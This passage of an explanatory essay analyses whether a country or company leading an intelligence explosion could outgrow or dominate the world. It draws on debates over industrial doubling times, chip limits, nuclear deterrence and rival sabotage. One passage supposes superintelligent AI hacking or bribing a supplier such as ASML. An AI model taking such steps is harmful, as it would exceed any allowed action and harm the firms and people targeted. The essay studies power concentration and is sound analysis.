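### Years or months?

Kokotajlo thought Davidson was too cautious, and argued that even a small country could outgrow the world if it had a big enough head start in the intelligence explosion and nobody attacked or blockaded it. After agreeing that followers with equally good AI could copy quickly, they mainly disagreed about how much the leader could do before followers had AI that good.

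Davidson expected the software explosion to end before the industrial explosion (very fast AI-driven growth in factories, robots and energy supply). If the industrial explosion still had many years left, a country such as Germany could use them to catch up.

Kokotajlo instead expected the two explosions to overlap, with the leader converting factories and designing robots while its software was still improving. By the time a rival had made up a six-month lag, the leader would have more than half of the world's output, weighted by its usefulness for further growth. The leader could then cut the rival off and keep growing faster.

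The leader could also use its industry to build weapons. Kokotajlo suggested that over the past century, a 20-year lead in military technology, or perhaps 40, would have let a country as small as Israel beat one as large as the United States. If everything moves 100 times as fast as normal, a six-month lead equals 50 years of progress at the normal pace. This depends on weapons production speeding up as much as research. If building and testing weapons became only five times as fast, a six-month lead would equal two and a half years.

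Kokotajlo's main example was Israel reaching superintelligent AI six months before the United States. Israel would sell software, drugs and films to the rest of the world and spend the money on minerals and machinery. While the Americans were still converting factories to build their first robots, Israel would already have advanced factories producing robots and weapons in large numbers. Kokotajlo withdrew the first version of the example, in which the United States had over ten times as much computing power, because the Americans would then catch up quickly.

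Davidson pointed out that the leader would need help from existing companies. ASML, a Dutch company, has a monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced chips. It could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and work with the follower instead. Kokotajlo replied that superintelligent AI could hack ASML, buy it, bribe its staff or go directly to its suppliers. Davidson answered that such companies keep important data on offline computers and in their employees' heads. ASML also built its factories from many years of its suppliers' output, so bypassing it would delay the leader by months.

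Kokotajlo also doubted that the leader would leave its rivals alone. A government or company that expected serious competition in six months would look for ways to delay it. A leading American company might propose pooling the country's computing power to beat China, with its own AI and executives in charge of the merged project. Davidson thought Kokotajlo's best argument was that a leader might keep its monopoly for years through sabotage.

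Davidson and Kokotajlo agreed that the leader could outgrow everyone else if it controlled more than half of the world's useful physical capital within six months of the software explosion ending. Davidson was unsure whether capital could double in under three months so soon after the explosion. Kokotajlo put the chance that superintelligent AI could design and build something like self-copying nanomachines in under three months at between 5% and 50%, and Davidson agreed that it was above 5%.

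### Two doublings

An invented example shows what the test requires. Suppose the leader has 20% of the world's physical capital and everyone else stands still. If it starts with 20 units to their 80, it needs to double twice to match them. That takes six months if capital doubles every three months, and two years if it doubles every year. (A leader with a share s needs log₂((1 − s)/s) doublings.)

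In practice, others would grow too. If the leader doubled every year and the rest every two years, the leader would take four years to reach half instead of two. If the leader doubled every three months and the rest every year, it would take eight months instead of six. Followers might instead start growing only when they got the leader's AI, six months later, and then match its pace. The leader's share would then stop rising at 50% with three-month doublings, or at 26% with yearly doublings.

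How much time the leader has depends on when it starts. If industrial growth begins only when software reaches the ceiling, as in Davidson's sequence, the amount of headroom hardly matters. A follower with a fixed six-month lag arrives within six months, so capital has to double at least every three months. If industrial growth begins as soon as the software gap is at its widest, as Kokotajlo's overlap would allow, extra headroom can give the leader more time. These are the earlier figures for a six-month lag, with everyone else's industry again standing still:

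| Leader's software progress | Headroom | Years until the gap falls to a factor of two | Long enough with three-month doublings? | Long enough with yearly doublings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 4 OOMs a year, then stops | 6 OOMs | 1.4 | Yes | No |
| Steady 4 OOMs a year, then stops | 16 OOMs | 3.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Speeds up without a speed limit, then slows | 6 OOMs | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| Speeds up without a speed limit, then slows | 16 OOMs | 1.2 | Yes | No |

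Headroom changes the answer only when industry doubles slowly and something limits the speed of software progress. In the steady case, the leader needs two years, which takes about 8 OOMs of headroom. It would have enough time at 11 OOMs, the middle of Forethought's range, but not at 6. The table's assumptions favor the leader, because a follower whose software is 50 times worse might still be able to run automated factories.

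Headroom could also affect how fast industry grows. Forethought describes a "bumpy" scenario, in which software progress slows after about 3 OOMs and hardware then improves slowly at first. In its "rapid" scenario, software improves by 6 OOMs or more within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to make and improve chips so much faster that hardware growth takes over before anyone notices a slowdown. Davidson's sequence resembles the bumpy scenario, and Kokotajlo's resembles the rapid one. Even the low end of Forethought's later range of 6 to 16 OOMs would be enough for the rapid scenario, though the leader would also have to make those gains quickly.

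### How fast could industry double?

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates the fastest rate at which an economy could expand if robots and AI replaced all its workers. Binder applies a method from the mathematician John von Neumann to US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the electricity and ore that go into aluminium.

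With American production methods from 2017, output could double about once a year. Growth is slower today partly because there aren't enough workers to staff more factories, and partly because people consume about four-fifths of output and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Robots would remove the shortage of workers. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock in place of someone earning $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. An automated economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months.

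It would take years to reach that pace, because today's economy makes too few of the machines that make other machines. Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 2* models the transition and uses energy production as the best single measure of the economy's size:

| Assumptions | Years until energy production doubles | Years until it quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment used as much as today | 4.3 | 6.2 |
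| Equipment used around the clock | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Around the clock, with half of output reinvested and six-month construction delays | 4.3 | 6.6 |

By this measure, a leader with 20% of the world's capital would need 3.8 to 6.6 years to reach half, instead of two. In the steady case above, even 3.8 years would require more than 15 OOMs of headroom, close to the top of Forethought's range. But production of machinery and metals would double within months, since it starts from a low base. A leader might therefore control most of the world's capacity to build machines well before it had half of the world's energy. Davidson and Kokotajlo both meant capital that is useful for further growth, so Binder's energy figures may overstate how long the conversion takes.

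*The AI industrial explosion part 3* allows production methods to change, but only to current or past techniques. An economy without human workers could do without most offices. It could also return to older methods that need more labour but less machinery, like those of a 1947 steel mill. With these changes, Binder's central estimate is a doubling every four to eight months. Once the economy had shifted towards making machines, two doublings would take 8 to 16 months.

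Construction delays matter more as growth gets faster. If each new piece of capital takes six months to become useful, an economy that would otherwise double every year takes about 16 months to double, and one that would otherwise double every three months takes six. To double every three months in practice, the leader would have to build factories much faster than anyone does now, or invent a kind of industry that doesn't need large factories.

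Records of real production surges give a rough check on these numbers. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, collected cases in which a sudden need forced manufacturers to expand. Converting their annual growth figures gives these doubling times:

| Product | Annual growth during the surge | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 4.65 times | 5 months |
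| US tanks, Second World War | 4.47 times | 6 months |
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 2.8 times | 8 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.91 times | 13 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.7 times | 16 months |

Output of a single product can grow much faster than a whole economy, because its makers can draw workers and materials from other industries. But these surges happened without robots or advanced AI, so they don't set an upper limit on what the leader could do.

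There are still very few useful robots. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with output doubling every six months, and 570,000 industrial arms, with output doubling about every eight years. The current global supply of precision gears would allow at most about 500,000 humanoids a year. They think production could plausibly reach 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 if demand exploded at the end of 2027. They assume that humans manage the expansion and that robots don't help build more robots, so a leader with superintelligent AI should do better.

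A leader's location could matter as much as its AI. The fastest new factories in China take six to nine months to build, while new factories in Western countries usually take two years or more. A Western leader with a two-year lead might use all of it waiting for its first new factories to open. It could save time by converting car plants, which takes six to ten months in the United States.

Many economists expect much slower growth. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, argue that "weak links" would restrain explosive growth. These are tasks that improve slowly and hold back everything that depends on them. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, so output could grow 20-fold before the economy ran short of labour. That is more than four doublings, and the leader in the example needs only two.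 However, this assumes that those workers could quickly learn the remaining task and move to it. If the leader has only a year, a few months of retraining would matter a lot, even though they would have little effect on growth over a decade.

Yearly doublings after several years of preparation are therefore easier to defend than three-month doublings soon after the software explosion. This favours Davidson's argument. Kokotajlo's depends more on new inventions, which Binder deliberately leaves out of the calculations.

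### After software, chips

Once software reaches its ceiling, competition shifts to chips. Forethought estimates that chip technology could still improve by about 6 orders of magnitude, and that chip production on Earth could grow by about another 5. It puts the probability that progress would accelerate once AI automates this work at 65% for chip technology alone and 80% for chip production alone, compared with about 50% for software. But turning a new design into a large stock of chips takes many months, and building a new chip factory takes years.

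Because of these delays, better chip technology alone would probably give the leader only a small advantage. The kind of chip that companies make now can provide about 2 of the 6 OOMs. *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu) gives a range of 50 to 1,000 times. If the leader took five years to gain those 2 OOMs, a follower six months behind would have chips only 1.6 times worse.

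A follower with identical software and chip designs could still end up permanently behind in the number of chips if the leader had taken most of the energy. The 5 OOMs of room to grow chip production depend on energy captured on Earth, and energy that runs one country's chips can't run another's. The premise that followers can reach the same ceiling therefore holds much better for ideas than for physical resources. But dividing up those resources would take time, because increasing chip production by 5 OOMs requires about 17 doublings. That would take 17 years at one doubling a year, or about four years at one every three months.

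The country with the best AI software could still be overtaken in industry. Forethought expects a software explosion to concentrate power among those who already have chips and algorithms, mostly in the United States. Improving chips would give more influence to Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. If robots had to build the factories as well, countries that can expand industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states, would also matter. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that authoritarian countries might grow their industry faster by saving more or ignoring environmental rules.

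On the other hand, better AI might help the leader most where people are the limiting factor. *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* (Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt) finds that a shortage of skilled workers will limit growth in chip manufacturing over the next decade. A leader with AI that could do those workers' jobs would escape this limit before its followers did. Binder thinks chips are too small a part of the economy to hold back industrial growth. But a commenter on *The AI industrial explosion part 1* argued that money might not be enough to expand such a complex industry quickly, and that chip production could become the bottleneck after several doublings.

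Space offers far more energy, since less than a billionth of the Sun's output reaches Earth. Forethought estimates that capturing all of it would allow chip production to increase by another nine orders of magnitude. Davidson argues that a country with 90% of world output could take 90% of the solar system's resources while it was ahead, even without winning every race into space, and keep them after its technological lead had disappeared. He is unsure whether an early start would let a country take a larger share of those resources than its share of world output. Other countries would also have strong reasons to resist once they saw what was happening.

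### Military and political shortcuts

Military conquest might not require the leader to own half of the world's capital. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 forecasts influenced American policymakers, as saying that a lead of "mere months could be decisive" if AI went from roughly human-level to far superhuman in that time. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, thinks that if only one country develops superintelligent AI, it is more than 50% likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* says that reaching some threshold a week before a rival would achieve nothing by itself. The outcome depends on the size of the gap in capability, and a rival that always stays nearly as good is unlikely to lose its independence.

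Nuclear weapons make conquest much harder, because a country that can still retaliate after a nuclear attack can threaten unacceptable damage, however poor it is. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study how AI affects national security, said in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has little power over Russia on issues Russia cares enough about. Winter-Levy also raised nuclear deterrence as an objection to Davidson's argument about economic growth, and Davidson agreed that leaving it out had been an oversight.

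Industrial superiority alone therefore looks insufficient against a nuclear power. Binder notes that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. That would matter a great deal in a conventional war, but the United States outproduces Russia by a factor of 15 and still doesn't control it. The leader would need to find a rival's nuclear weapons or intercept nearly all of them. Amadori and colleagues describe how robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every missile. The leader would first have to build those factories, and then trust a defence never tested in a real nuclear war.

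A large enough economic lead might eventually bring the necessary technology. According to Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, twice a rival's output could mean a 30-year advantage in technology. That figure probably comes from how long economies have recently taken to double, which is about 30 years. But an automated economy can double by building more of the same factories, in which case the larger economy might have more weapons than its rival but not better ones.

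In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also question whether winning the race would allow complete domination. They note that if it doesn't, losing is much less frightening, because the other countries together can resist the winner and may catch up in time.

Gaining political control might be the fastest way to make a lead permanent, since a government can change a law or merge companies without building anything. Davidson describes how an AI company with a few months' lead could buy up most of the available chips, lobby for favourable rules and make the government depend on its services. The change could also be hard to reverse once AI did most of the work. Binder points out that governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and a government with robots would need them much less.

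However, capturing one government doesn't stop followers in other countries. To outgrow the whole world, a company would still need a vast amount of physical capital. Davidson estimates that everyone else has about $400 trillion, so a company that had acquired $1 trillion would need nine doublings to exceed that. If it had nine months before others caught up, its capital would have to double every month. Davidson originally thought this unlikely, and would still bet against it, but found it more plausible after the exchange with Kokotajlo, because by the end of the software explosion the company would have much better AI and more experience with robots. A company with $250 billion could make the required 11 doublings in about six months if the first took a month and each took 13% less time than the one before.

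### Would rivals wait?

All these calculations assume that other countries let the leader continue. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that they wouldn't. Under what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, any state that made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. This would resemble nuclear deterrence, except that rivals would threaten to stop the leader before it succeeded.

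*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* doubts that such a threat would work. A rival has no obvious point at which to attack, and its spies probably couldn't measure the leader's progress reliably enough to justify a war. A leader that reached superintelligence before anyone struck could prevent the attack. A fast software explosion makes this problem worse, because the decisive progress might take only a few months and happen inside data centres that look unchanged from outside.

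Industrial growth is much easier to see. A country that spent two years covering its land with power stations and robot factories would give its rivals plenty of warning. The slow forms of conversion are therefore doubly risky for the leader, since they give followers time both to improve their software and to organise a response. Three-month doublings would leave rivals much less time for either.

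Rivals also have little reason to trust a leader's promise of restraint because, as Delaney explains, nobody could enforce it after the leader had gained a decisive advantage. But attacking is dangerous too, especially if the leader has nuclear weapons. Burdette and Demelash (2025) conclude in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that preventive war is unlikely. They think a war to preserve a monopoly on advanced AI is more likely than one to prevent a monopoly.

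That finding complicates the case for convergence. According to a RAND paper on the same subject, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, an attack is most likely when leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages and lasting rewards for getting there first. A follower that expects to catch up has less to fear from waiting, so believing in a software ceiling might make it less likely to attack. But the same belief could make the leader more dangerous, because it would expect to lose its advantage soon.
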